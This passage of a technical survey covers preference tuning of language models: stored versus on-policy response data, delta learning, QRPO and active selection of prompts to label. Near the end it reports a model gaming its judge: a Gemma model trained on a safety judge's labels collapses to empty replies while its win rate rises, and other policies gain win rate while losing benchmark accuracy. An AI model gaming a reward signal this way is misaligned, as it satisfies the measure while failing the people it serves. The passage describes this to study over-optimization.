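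Llama-3's responses won 62% of the comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. After a round of training on stored data, Zephyr's share rose to 66%. Across five models trained with DPO, the test picked the better data in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was a Zephyr model that had trained on its own responses. Its responses won 58% of comparisons, but it then gained 8.52 points from stored data and only 5.46 from more of its own. GPT-4 gave those responses a win rate of 46%, so its judgment of which source was better differed from PairRM's. The test made a bigger error with the SLiC loss, where it favored on-policy data for a Llama-3 model that had trained on stored responses, and the model's win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7%.

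The test only shows which source produces better responses by the judge's standard. It doesn't measure variety, so its success supports the advice on when to switch more than the explanation for that advice.

### Which policy should the data cover?

Sun and colleagues see their results as a challenge to the idea that on-policy data are always superior. That idea does not follow from coverage theorems, whose guarantees depend on how well the data cover the target policy. A stronger model may generate that policy's responses more often than the learner does, so its data may provide better coverage.

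Suppose the target policy gives an excellent kind of answer half the time. The learner gives it once in 1,000 samples, and the stored responses contain it once in 10. The target's coverage coefficient is then about 250 for on-policy data and 2.8 for stored data. In 10,000 pairs, the excellent answer appears about 20 times if the data are on-policy and 2,000 times if they are stored. If a round of training on stored data raises the learner's rate to 30%, the coefficient for on-policy data falls to 1.2, and on-policy data become the better choice. Zephyr's results follow this pattern.

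Stored and on-policy responses also correct different errors. Stored responses from stronger models include answers to which the learner assigns too little probability, but only sampling from the learner itself reliably produces the answers to which it assigns too much. This would explain why Zephyr did best when trained on stored data first and then on its own responses.

Llama-3's dataset was probably such a poor starting point for Zephyr because two responses from one model tend to be alike, so comparing them provides little information. Google DeepMind's offline policy likewise learned little from pairs in which a strong policy had written both responses. Coverage of good responses does not explain Zephyr's result, since Llama-3's responses were better than the stored ones.

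### SimpleMix: half stored, half on-policy

The best source of responses may also depend on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with either the stored responses or new, on-policy ones from the starting model. A 27-billion-parameter reward model labelled both. On AlpacaEval prompts, split by topic, the model trained on on-policy data scored 5.72 points higher on mathematics and 7.02 higher on coding, but 2.85 lower on creative writing and 3.29 lower on personal recommendations.

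The gains on mathematics and coding agree with Meta's semi-online experiments. The deficits on open-ended prompts are less certain, because AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts across all topics. Even a topic with 200 prompts would have a standard error of about 3 points on each win rate.

Their remedy, SimpleMix, draws half of the responses from each source and keeps the total number of pairs the same. They also tried it on the pre-preference-tuning checkpoint of Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The figures are length-corrected win rates over all AlpacaEval prompts.

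| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Tülu 3 checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.36% | 8.52% |
| Stored | 27.87% | 14.23% |
| On-policy | 27.28% | 15.17% |
| Half of each | 29.41% | 20.64% |

Li and Khashabi report that the mixture balances performance on reasoning and open-ended prompts. It also beat HyPO, which adds a KL penalty on fresh samples and scored 27.91% and 18.11%. Their main reported gain over the single sources, 6.03 points, is the Tülu model's average across two datasets. The same average for Llama-3.1 is about 3.0 points.

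The table also shows that the three-to-one ratio for Llama-3 applies to one particular setup, not to Llama models in general. Stored and on-policy data did equally well with a closely related model and the same prompts, but a different judge and different training settings.

The stored half of the mixture may have helped mainly because its responses were better. The mixture's responses had an average reward of −3.39, against −9.44 for ordinary on-policy samples. More variety did not account for the mixture's success. Sampling on-policy responses at a higher temperature, which makes them more random, lowered the win rate slightly, from 26.94% to 26.18%, and asking the model for different answers lowered it to 21.41%. Both methods also produced worse responses.

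### The preferred response matters more

If better responses are the main benefit, it would help to know on which side of the pair they belong. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, start from the policy that minimises the DPO loss. Suppose winners come from a distribution π₊ and losers independently from π₋. Given two responses a and b, the odds that a is the winner are π₊(a) · π₋(b) to π₊(b) · π₋(a). DPO has to reproduce these odds with its implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), which must therefore equal log(π₊/π₋) plus a constant. The best policy is

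π(y | x) proportional to π_ref(y | x) · (π₊(y | x) / π₋(y | x))^(1/β)

If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the optimal policy is π₊, the distribution of preferred responses, so DPO learns to copy them. The rejected responses affect the result only through the ratio π₊/π₋, where π₋ is their distribution. Making them worse mostly changes π₋ on bad responses, which the policy would rarely produce anyway because π₊ is already near zero there.

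To test this, Pan and colleagues used a reward model to rank five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained the Tülu 3 checkpoint on different pairings of those responses. GSM8K tests school mathematics. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Preferred | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2.0 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
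| Best | Low | 34.5 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |

Changing the rejected response moved the AlpacaEval score by at most 2.9 points, while changing the preferred one moved it by 10.7. A better preferred response also widens the reward gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the two effects. Raising the average reward of the preferred responses by 2.2 units added 8.7 points when the gap was held at about 3.5 units. Nearly halving the gap lowered the score by only 1.4 points when the preferred responses were unchanged. These large effects are specific to chat, however, and GSM8K scores barely changed.

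Another setup keeps the winners fixed and samples the losers from the current policy. For small β, the loss pushes winners up and losers down with almost equal weight. But the gradient of the log-probability of a policy's own samples averages to zero, because its probabilities must add up to 1. The losers' contribution therefore cancels to first order, and training does little more than imitate the winners with a KL penalty. In the experiment, plain imitation scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval and this form of DPO scored 37.6.

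When a tenth of the data was fresh (on-policy), the score still rose from 34.5 to 39.4 if the stored preferred responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 if they were poor. We would expect this if stored preferred responses cover the target and on-policy responses cover the learner's own mistakes.

Pan and colleagues also prove that training doesn't change the probability of a response outside the data, but their proof assumes that it adjusts each response's probability separately, which doesn't happen in real networks.

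### Delta learning: weak responses that teach a stronger model

A model can even improve by learning from responses worse than its own. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that the difference in quality within a pair, the delta, can be enough to improve the model. They trained the Tülu 3 checkpoint on pairs of responses, one from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. They always labeled the larger model's response as the winner, without judging the individual pairs.

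The checkpoint's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Tülu 3's own preference data, which relied on much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements, raised it to 63.0. The 3-billion-parameter model itself averages 57.5. Training on winners from the 1.5-billion-parameter model and losers from a model a third its size still raised the checkpoint's average to 59.3, although the 1.5-billion-parameter model averages only 45.8.

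Pan and colleagues' formula shows how stored responses can do as well as fresh ones. Suppose a single number measures quality, and each source's responses vary around their average in a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The reference policy averages 5, the winners 3 and the losers 2. Then log(π₊/π₋) rises by 1 for each unit of quality, and the tuned policy averages 5 + 1/β, or 6 at β = 1. Winners averaging 8 and losers averaging 7 would give the same result, because it depends only on the gap between the two averages.

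But the data show this trend only at qualities of about 2 and 3, and the policy depends on it continuing at 6. Weak pairs cover the target's responses poorly, but they can still cover the features that separate good responses from bad ones. That is enough if the same features still matter at higher quality.

A deliberately artificial experiment by Geng and colleagues shows how far such extrapolation can go. They took a Llama model that averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer and trained it on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two. The model then averaged 81.1 headings per answer, turning nearly every word into a heading. Training the original model to imitate the three-heading answers instead lowered its average to 4.4.

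They also prove a version of the result for logistic regression, where a model is a direction in a space of d dimensions and its accuracy depends on its angle to the true direction. Subtracting a weak teacher from a slightly better one leaves a vector that points partly in the true direction. The vector also contains the teachers' errors, but these do little harm when d is large, because they are nearly perpendicular to the unrelated errors of the student, the model being trained. Suppose the cosine with the true direction is 0.8 for the student and 0.4 and 0.3 for the teachers. The useful signal is 0.036, and the typical size of the harmful term is 0.64/√d. With 100 dimensions the harmful term is 0.064, which is larger than the signal, but with 10,000 it is only 0.006.

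The two papers seem to disagree about the value of good winners. Geng and colleagues compared 21 pairings of Qwen models and found that better winners added little once they reached the learner's level. The size of the delta between winner and loser predicted the result better, up to about 0.55 on a five-point quality scale. Pan and colleagues started from the same checkpoint and found that the winners' quality mattered most. The choice of benchmarks probably explains part of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues saw their large effect on AlpacaEval, which is only one of the 11 benchmarks in Geng and colleagues' average.

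### When both responses are better than the learner's

Two of the 21 pairings left the trained model worse than it was before training. Both used winners from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and losers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one. Geng and colleagues noticed that the trained model came to assign less probability to both winners and losers, and they suspect that this does the most harm when both are better than the model's own responses.

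Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, avoid this by giving each response its own target. Their method, QRPO, uses a response's quantile q, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. These quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the normaliser Z computable at last: it equals β · (exp(1/β) − 1). Training then fits

β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = q − β log Z

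At β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77, so QRPO's target probability for a response is higher than its reference probability if the response beats more than 77% of the reference policy's responses. If two stored responses beat 99% and 95% of them, their targets are about nine and six times their reference probabilities. DPO could satisfy the same preference pair while lowering both probabilities. QRPO also limits how far the ideal policy moves from the reference policy, since no response's target is more than about ten times its reference probability.

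QRPO requires a reward model that can score individual responses, and new samples from the reference policy to compute the quantiles. Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO and two related methods, training each in more than 200 settings that varied the model, dataset, training parameters and distribution shift. QRPO consistently ranked at or near the top on chat. On LeetCode programming problems, it raised the average pass rate from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO. Imitating only correct solutions lowered the pass rate to 18.8%.

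### The Olmo 3 recipe and its limits

Ai2 adopted delta learning for its open model Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that, by the preference stage, imitating the available good responses no longer improved the model. Ai2 therefore paired those responses, generated by Qwen3-32B, with much worse ones from Qwen3-0.6B, and reports gains across a wide range of benchmarks. It also found that these pairs and judge-labelled pairs complement each other.

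The same preference data can produce different results on different models. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes reusing Olmo 3's pairs to train a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only some of its sub-networks. DPO made this model less accurate, although it caused no such problem in a conventional model. The developers then switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the sub-networks. The settings of these mechanisms suited earlier training stages, which used higher learning rates. After that change, DPO improved the responses and preserved the model's reasoning.

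A more basic objection is to using a single pair of models. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on responses from several such pairs. On average, its score over four benchmarks fell by 0.14 points. Training on responses to the same prompts from many models, ranked by a judge, raised it by 4.80 points. One of the pairs was Qwen3-32B preferred over Qwen3-0.6B, as in Olmo 3, but without the written reasoning that Olmo 3's data include.

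Their explanation is that style gives away the author. Suppose the larger model uses some formatting habit in a share p₊ of its responses and the smaller one in a share p₋. Anyone who looks only at this habit, and guesses when it doesn't distinguish the two responses, can pick the winner with accuracy

½ + ½ · |p₊ − p₋|

Suppose one model's responses always win, and a habit appears in 80% of them but only 30% of the losing model's. Guessing the winner from the habit alone, with ties broken at random, is then right 75% of the time, and more data from the same two models doesn't reduce that accuracy. When responses come from many sources, the habit sometimes appears in the winner and sometimes in the loser, so its predictive value tends to cancel out. In the terms of the logistic-regression theorem, the errors from a fixed pair of models are systematic, and the learner can mistake them for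 the useful signal.

Curci and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only the formatting of answers to school mathematics problems. It scored a random answer from the larger model above one from the smaller model 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another. Policies trained on answers from a single pair of models classified their training pairs much more accurately than policies trained on the judged mixture, but did worse on benchmarks.

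The experiment does not prove that formatting caused the loss, because nobody trained again without it. As an indirect test, Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models, still without a judge. Average gains rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for a small Qwen model and from 0.82 to 2.00 for a small Gemma model, but fell slightly, from 0.14 to 0.06, for Mistral-7B. All three gains remained well below those from the judged mixture.

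## One rare prompt: choosing which prompts to label

Developers choose prompts as well as responses, and a labelling budget rarely covers every prompt they have. *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Mehta, Neopane et al., 2023) notes that developers usually draw prompts uniformly from a set meant to represent what the model will face later. This keeps the training prompts similar to the test prompts. However, *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty et al., 2024) proves that uniform sampling can still leave the policy badly wrong on a prompt the sample missed.

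### Five hundred labels for 10,000 prompts

Their example has N prompts and two possible responses to each. The first response is always better. Rewards are weighted sums of two features, and the true weights are

θ = α · (1/2, √3/2)

where α sets the scale. A label depends only on the difference in reward, so all that matters about a prompt is z, the first response's features minus the second's. For all but one of the prompts z = (1, 0), and for the rare prompt z = (−1/2, √3/2). The first response's advantage is the inner product of θ and z. It is α · 1/2 on an ordinary prompt and α · (−1/4 + 3/4) on the rare one, which is the same number.

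Das and colleagues set α = 2 ln(N − 1). With 10,000 prompts, α is 18.42 and the first response is better by 9.21 on every prompt, so people pick it 99.99% of the time.

If we collect 500 labels on randomly drawn prompts, the chance that none of them concerns the rare prompt is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.951. If none does, the chance that all 500 labels favour the first response is also 0.951, so the probability of both is 0.905.

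In that case the labels are evidence only about the first weight. Because they are unanimous, a larger first weight always fits them better. Das and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector to α, so the best fit puts all that length into the first weight, which gives (18.42, 0).

| Prompt | Number | z | True advantage of first response | Learned advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,999 | (1, 0) | 9.21 | 18.42 |
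| Rare | 1 | (−1/2, √3/2) | 9.21 | −9.21 |

The learned reward ranks 9,999 prompts correctly and the rare one wrongly, and a policy that follows it loses 9.21 there.

The failure can occur without unanimous labels. If training slightly penalises large weights, the second weight goes to zero because no label gives information about it, and any positive first weight then gives the wrong ranking on the rare prompt. The failure now requires only that the sample miss that prompt, which happens 95% of the time.

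A single label on the rare prompt would almost always repair the ranking. Rarity is harmful here only because no other prompt provides evidence about the second weight. Zhu and colleagues' four-response example had the same kind of gap, but between responses to one prompt. Random sampling also works with enough labels. With 30,000, the chance of missing the rare prompt falls to 5%. The theorem, however, is about labeling budgets much smaller than the number of prompts.

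### The worst prompt and the average prompt

Das and colleagues measure a policy by its loss on its worst prompt:

maximum over x of (best available reward for x − reward of the policy's response to x)

By this measure the policy loses 9.21. Its average loss over all 10,000 prompts is 9.21 / 10,000, or about 0.0009, which is too small to notice. A test on 500 random prompts would miss the failure 95% of the time.

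The importance of the failure therefore depends on the kind of prompt the rare one represents. The average hides a serious fault if the prompt is a question about an overdose, but labeling an odd request that nobody will repeat is mostly wasted effort. The worst-prompt measure has one advantage when the test distribution is uncertain, because a bound on the worst prompt holds for any mixture of the prompts it covers.

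In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) object that the measure depends only on the top response. A reward model that identifies the best of three responses but ranks the other two in the wrong order has zero loss, although such mistakes can matter when the model is used to guide training. They also object that research using this measure has produced only worst-case guarantees, which don't improve when the problem is easy.

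### APO: label the greatest uncertainty

The remedy of Das and colleagues is active preference optimization (APO), a form of active selection. After each label, it refits the weights and computes an uncertainty for every prompt and pair of responses:

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), with H = λI + sum over past labels of s · z zᵀ

Here s is the slope of the logistic function at the predicted reward difference, and λ is a small constant. The matrix H measures how much evidence the labels provide in each direction of feature space, so u is large when z points in a direction with little evidence. APO sends the prompt and pair with the largest u to the labeller.

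In the example, all the vectors z have length 1, so APO may label any prompt first. If it labels an ordinary one, uncertainty falls along the first feature, and the rare prompt becomes the most uncertain. APO therefore labels the rare prompt by the second round.

The general guarantee follows from two facts. The loss on any prompt is at most the average, over all T rounds, of that prompt's uncertainty times the error in the weights. Because APO always labels the most uncertain pair, no prompt's uncertainty can exceed that of the pair it chose. The chosen uncertainties can't stay large either, because each label adds evidence in the direction it tests. With d features, their squares add up to at most about κ · d · log T, so their average is at most about

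√(κ · d · log T / T)

Apart from logarithms, the loss on every prompt then shrinks as 1/√T.

The factor κ is the largest possible value of 1/s. It equals 4 if all preferences are close to even, but 10,000 if people can prefer one response 99.99% of the time. In the rare-prompt example, the permitted weights allow a reward difference of 18.42, which makes κ about 100 million. Even with every other factor set to 1, the bound would not fall to 1 until T reached 100 million. The bound is therefore far too loose to show that APO solves the example almost at once.

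The theorem also assumes a linear reward with known features. Das and colleagues give a second version for general preference functions. It discards responses that are reliably worse and stops labelling a prompt once only one response remains. Its bound is looser by a factor of √κ when applied to the Bradley-Terry model.

A more practical difficulty is that APO waits for each label before choosing the next pair. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, use a G-optimal design to choose all the pairs before any labels arrive. For weights of length at most 1, the worst-prompt loss is about d/√T, and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors. But the developer must have the whole pool of prompts from the start. If prompts arrive one at a time and the learner has to pick a pair for each before seeing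 the next, then for some sequences the loss doesn't shrink as labels are added, whatever rule the learner follows.

Choosing by uncertainty alone can also waste labels. Suppose one pair's reward difference lies between 2 and 6, and another's between −0.5 and 0.7. Choosing by uncertainty would label the first pair because its interval is wider, even though its winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun subtract the size of the estimated difference from half the interval's width, which gives −2 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, and label the pair with the larger result. In their example, there are d unrelated pairs, and all have a reward difference of 1 except one, which has a difference of ε. Choosing by width takes on the order of d/ε² labels, while their rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 10,000 and 200.

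But their goal is to rank every pair correctly, including near-ties. Misranking the close pair lowers the reward by only 0.1, so a developer who cares about the quality of the policy's answers might reasonably leave that pair undecided.

### AE-Borda: optimistic and pessimistic values

*Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) uses the same worst-prompt measure but turns comparisons into scores for single responses. The Borda function of a response is the probability that it beats a response chosen uniformly at random for the same prompt. If a prompt has three possible responses with rewards of 3, 1 and 0, their Borda values are about 0.78, 0.45 and 0.27, counting each response as having a 50% chance of beating itself. The response with the highest reward always has the highest Borda value too.

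This makes estimation easy. Pick any response, compare it with a random one, and record 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the response's Borda value, so ordinary regression can estimate it, along with an upper and a lower confidence bound. The method, AE-Borda, then chooses the prompt with the largest gap

highest upper bound of any response − highest lower bound of any response

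Suppose a prompt has two responses, one with a Borda value between 0.6 and 0.8 and the other between 0.1 and 0.7. The gap between the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. For a second prompt, the intervals run from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.35 to 0.65, so the gap is 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35. AE-Borda labels the second prompt because its gap is larger, even though the first prompt has the widest single interval. The gap measures how uncertain the value of the best response is, and uncertainty about a response that is probably poor adds little to it.

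For the chosen prompt, AE-Borda compares the response with the highest upper bound to a random one. After the last label, the policy cautiously picks the response with the highest lower bound from any round. With linear features, Mehta and colleagues prove that the loss on the worst prompt is about d · log T/√T.

The proof by Mehta and colleagues requires the reward and the Borda function to be smooth in the same sense. Das and colleagues object that this need not hold under the Bradley-Terry model, where the Borda function is a non-linear function of the reward. Mehta and colleagues had checked the assumption on 1,000 simulated rewards for each of several problem sizes. The Borda function was smoother than the reward in 89% of cases when prompts and responses each had one dimension, and in every case for the larger problems. With no prompt, it was smoother in only 16% of cases.

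Das and colleagues also consider it wasteful to compare a response with a random one. If one response is sensible and the other random, people nearly always choose the sensible one, so the label provides little information. In *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025) criticise how both groups choose responses, because comparing poor responses is an inefficient way to find the best one. They keep APO's way of choosing prompts but estimate the reward with a neural network. For each prompt, they compare the response the network currently scores highest with another that might be better.

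For a language model, a uniformly random response would be a meaningless string of tokens. AE-Borda-DPO therefore draws the opponent from the reference policy, so the Borda value becomes a win rate against that policy. It estimates uncertainty with dropout, running the trained policy several times with different parts of the network switched off at random and measuring how much the log-probabilities vary. At each step, it scores 96 prompts, keeps the 32 with the largest gaps, obtains labels for new responses to them, and trains with DPO.

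### Sentiment, dialogue, haiku and trivia

For language models, Das and colleagues used a batch version of APO that selects from stored pairs. It ranks all the pairs by uncertainty, labels a whole batch, and only then updates the uncertainties. This saves computation, but one batch can contain many near-copies of the same uncertain pair.

They trained GPT-2 to write positive continuations of film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. A reward model trained on 5% of a pool of 5,000 pairs, selected by APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. When they trained policies with PPO, the policy whose reward model used 10% of the pool, selected by APO, won 60% of comparisons against the policy whose reward model used a random 40%. APO also did better than an offline method by Mehta and colleagues.

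The second test used Anthropic's dialogues and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with a Mistral-7B reward model as the true reward. With 2,000 labels each, APO's policy again won 60% of comparisons against random selection. But Das and colleagues had built the training pool to make careful selection matter. Hard pairs, whose rewards differed by less than 1, made up 56% of the pool, compared with about 43% of the source data. The advantage might be smaller with a more typical pool.

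Mehta and colleagues first tested AE-Borda on ten simulated reward functions, with 500 comparisons for each. It had lower median and worst-prompt losses than two methods that chose prompts at random. They then ran eight experiments on language models, using GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B with four datasets: Anthropic's dialogues, Reddit questions and answers, instructions for writing haiku, and questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. GPT-4o-mini labelled the new responses and GPT-4o judged the results.

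They report that AE-Borda-DPO consistently beat uniform selection, especially late in training, with gains of up to 13% or more over the baselines. They acknowledge that the results are "somewhat noisy with high standard error" because they lacked the resources to repeat each experiment with many random seeds. On *Jeopardy!*, neither method significantly improved the win rate.

The language-model experiments reported reward accuracy or win rates over ordinary test prompts, and none measured performance on the worst prompt. They show whether selection reduces the labels needed to reach a given average performance, but not whether it finds rare failures like the one in the theorem. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests newer models in online DPO and raises doubts about whether selection beats random choice even on average.

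### Selected prompts are a shifted sample

By design, active selection makes the training prompts differ from the pool they came from. Suppose a topic makes up 10% of the pool but receives half the labels. Each of its prompts then counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times as much in the training loss as under random sampling, and every other prompt counts 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times as much. In the far more extreme rare-prompt example, the vectors point in only two directions, and a G-optimal design divides the labels equally between them. The rare prompt would get 250 of the 500 labels, 5,000 times as many as it would get on average under random sampling.

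The new proportions do no harm if the model can fit every prompt at once. The best policy for one prompt does not depend on how often the others appear, and in the rare-prompt example one set of weights is right for all 10,000 prompts. The proportions do harm when shared parameters force a compromise between prompts. Suppose a simple policy must use a single length for all its answers. The selected topic needs 300 words, other topics need 100, and the loss is the squared distance from the right length. Training on the pool's proportions gives 120 words. Training on the selected labels gives 200, which raises the average loss over the pool from 3,600 to 10,000.

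Importance weighting can restore the original proportions. Each labelled prompt gets a weight equal to its group's share of the pool divided by that group's share of the labels, which is 0.2 for the selected topic and 1.8 for the rest. Weighting can also increase variance. The average squared weight is 0.5 · 0.2² + 0.5 · 1.8² = 1.64, so if losses vary equally in both groups, 10,000 weighted labels estimate the average loss about as precisely as 6,100 random ones. Otherwise, the increase can be smaller, or variance can even fall. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, show that weighting reduces variance when selection favours the examples with the highest losses, since those then get the smallest weights.

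Weighting also requires every prompt to have some chance of selection. APO always takes the most uncertain pair, so weighting cannot make up for the absence of pairs that are never the most uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing at random some of the time. If one label in ten goes to a randomly drawn pair, a pair that APO would never pick gets a weight of about 10. The exact weights also depend on the order of selection, because each labelled pair leaves the pool.

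Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on the model. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, it clearly improved a linear regression, which could not fit all the data, so fitting some points better meant fitting others worse. For a neural network that classified images, it removed the bias but made the trained model slightly worse. They explain that such a network tends to overfit its training examples, which makes its loss look too low. Selecting hard examples makes the loss look too high, and the two errors partly cancel. A reward that is linear in a few fixed features resembles their regression, while a fully trained language model is probably closer to the network. But their networks had about 80,000 parameters and learned from a few dozen labels, so this is only indirect evidence about preference tuning.

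Restoring the pool's proportions is also less useful if the test prompts will differ from the pool. A developer who cares about performance on the worst prompt may not want this correction, because it removes most of the extra weight that selection gave to unusual prompts.

Selected data can cause problems when someone later trains a different model on it. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that weights may correct the distribution in theory, while the unweighted sample still has a different distribution. Public preference datasets usually don't record how likely each pair was to be included, so later users could not compute the weights.

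### Choosing stored pairs or requesting new responses

Selecting from an existing dataset changes how often each stored pair appears in training, but it can't add a response that the dataset lacks. If the one-in-10,000 response from the earlier examples appears in two of the 10,000 pairs in a pool, a good selection rule could include both among the 500 labelled. Their share of the labelled set would then be twenty times their share of the pool, and the developer could ask several people to judge each one.

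Requesting new responses removes this limit for any response the current policy writes reasonably often. AE-Borda-DPO requests new responses, while the batch version of APO only reorders stored pairs. Both research groups already had labels for every comparison in their stored-data experiments, so those experiments simulate the saving in labels.

Mehta and colleagues explain in an appendix why their online rule can't run directly on stored data. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses from the same dataset. If that training worked perfectly, the reference policy would reproduce the stored winner for every prompt. The Borda value of a response is its chance of beating the reference policy, so every stored comparison would be against the winner and recorded as a loss. With every label equal to 0, the estimated Borda function is 0 everywhere, and the labels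 provide no basis for preferring one prompt to another. Real fine-tuning is imperfect, so the failure would be less complete, but the labels would still be heavily skewed toward 0.

Their offline method, AE-DPO, does not use the reference policy as an opponent. It puts upper and lower bounds on the implicit reward of each stored response and selects the prompts with the largest gap between the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound. The theoretical guarantee does not cover this method. AE-DPO may also favour long answers, because it sums the bounds over tokens. For each token, the bounds extend four standard deviations either way, so if each token's log-probability has a standard deviation of 0.1, the upper and lower bounds are 80 apart for a 100-token response and 16 apart for a 20-token one.

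With Llama-7B, AE-DPO had the best win rates late in training on both Anthropic's dialogues and the Reddit data, though Mehta and colleagues again call the results noisy. In the *Jeopardy!* dataset, a correct answer ranks above an empty one, and an empty one above a wrong one, so a policy can learn to abstain when it doesn't know. Policies trained on stored pairs more often abstained from questions they would have got wrong than policies trained on their own responses did. Mehta and colleagues attribute this to their lack of control over the new pairs, since the labeller has few chances to prefer a blank answer when the model rarely gives one.

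## Active selection tested against random choice

Any rule for choosing what to label should be tested against random choice, which takes almost no computation. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares active selection with random choice in online DPO, where the policy being trained generates all the candidate responses. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate, and it made each training cycle take about 20 times as long.

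### Twenty-seven comparisons in online DPO

Oh and colleagues used four models with up to 7 billion parameters and three tasks with 10,000 examples each. The harmlessness and helpfulness tasks came from Anthropic's dialogues, and the general instruction task came from UltraFeedback. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred responses. In each later cycle, the model wrote several responses to each prompt in a batch, a judge model labelled some pairs of responses, and the first model trained on the labelled pairs.

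The random arm drew its pairs uniformly. The active arm first kept the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated by averaging −log π(y | x) over the sampled responses. From those prompts it took the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward.

APO, described in the previous section, labels the pairs whose reward difference is most uncertain. The active arm here instead selects pairs with a large difference in implicit reward, which the policy already ranks firmly. DPO puts most weight on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, so a pair with a difference of 3 has a weight of 0.95 if the label contradicts the policy's ranking and 0.05 if it agrees. A pair with no difference has a weight of 0.5.

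The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, through Beaver (trained for safety) and the stronger Skywork, to OpenAI's GPT-5 family. In each setting, the same judge labelled the training pairs and measured the final win rate against the starting policy. Averaged over three runs, random choice had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, and active selection in the other 10. Random choice led in all six combinations with GPT-5 judges, three of which used UltraFeedback and Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model tested.

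| Judge | Random choice | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

A win rate of 50% means no improvement on the starting policy, so the active arm learned almost nothing here. We would expect this if most labels matched the policy's existing ranking.

A cycle took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds without it. If each cycle labels 64 pairs, the batch size in training, active selection adds less than 3 seconds per label. A person takes much longer than that to judge a pair, so the added time is a drawback mainly when a model supplies the labels. With human labellers, active selection would be worth the extra computation if it reduced the number of labels needed even slightly, but these results provide no evidence that it does.

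### High win rates and collapsed policies

Oh and colleagues also tracked accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, such as tests of common sense. They report that policies trained on DeBERTa's labels often reached win rates above 90% while accuracy fell by more than 10 points. However, the averages can hide large differences between runs. On harmlessness, Llama-3.2-3B with random pairs averaged a win rate of 73.7% and lost 11.5 points of accuracy, but its win rates varied so much that one of the three runs must have won only about 30% of comparisons. That may well have been the run that lost the accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B is a clearer case of a high win rate alongside lower accuracy. Its win rate was 97.9%, and it lost 5.3 points of accuracy, with little variation in that loss between runs.

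In another case, training on Beaver's labels led Gemma-2B to produce empty replies. Its average reply fell from 206 characters to 59 after 200 steps and to 0 by step 500, while its win rate rose above 70%. A safety judge may have scored empty replies well because they can't cause harm. This is an extreme form of the over-optimization in OpenAI's simulated-labeller experiment.

Active selection did better than random choice in some of these fragile settings. The table shows the average change in accuracy, with the standard deviation over three runs, for all seven settings where either method lost more than 9 points.

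| Task | Judge | Model | Random choice | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | −12.35 ± 14.08 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | −11.54 ± 16.03 | −0.88 ± 0.95 |
| UltraFeedback | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | +1.11 ± 0.57 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |
| UltraFeedback | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | −10.44 ± 17.88 | −0.68 ± 0.72 |
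| UltraFeedback | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | −9.44 ± 15.78 | −9.50 ± 14.57 |
| UltraFeedback | Skywork | Gemma-2B | −9.63 ± 17.11 | −9.40 ± 16.83 |

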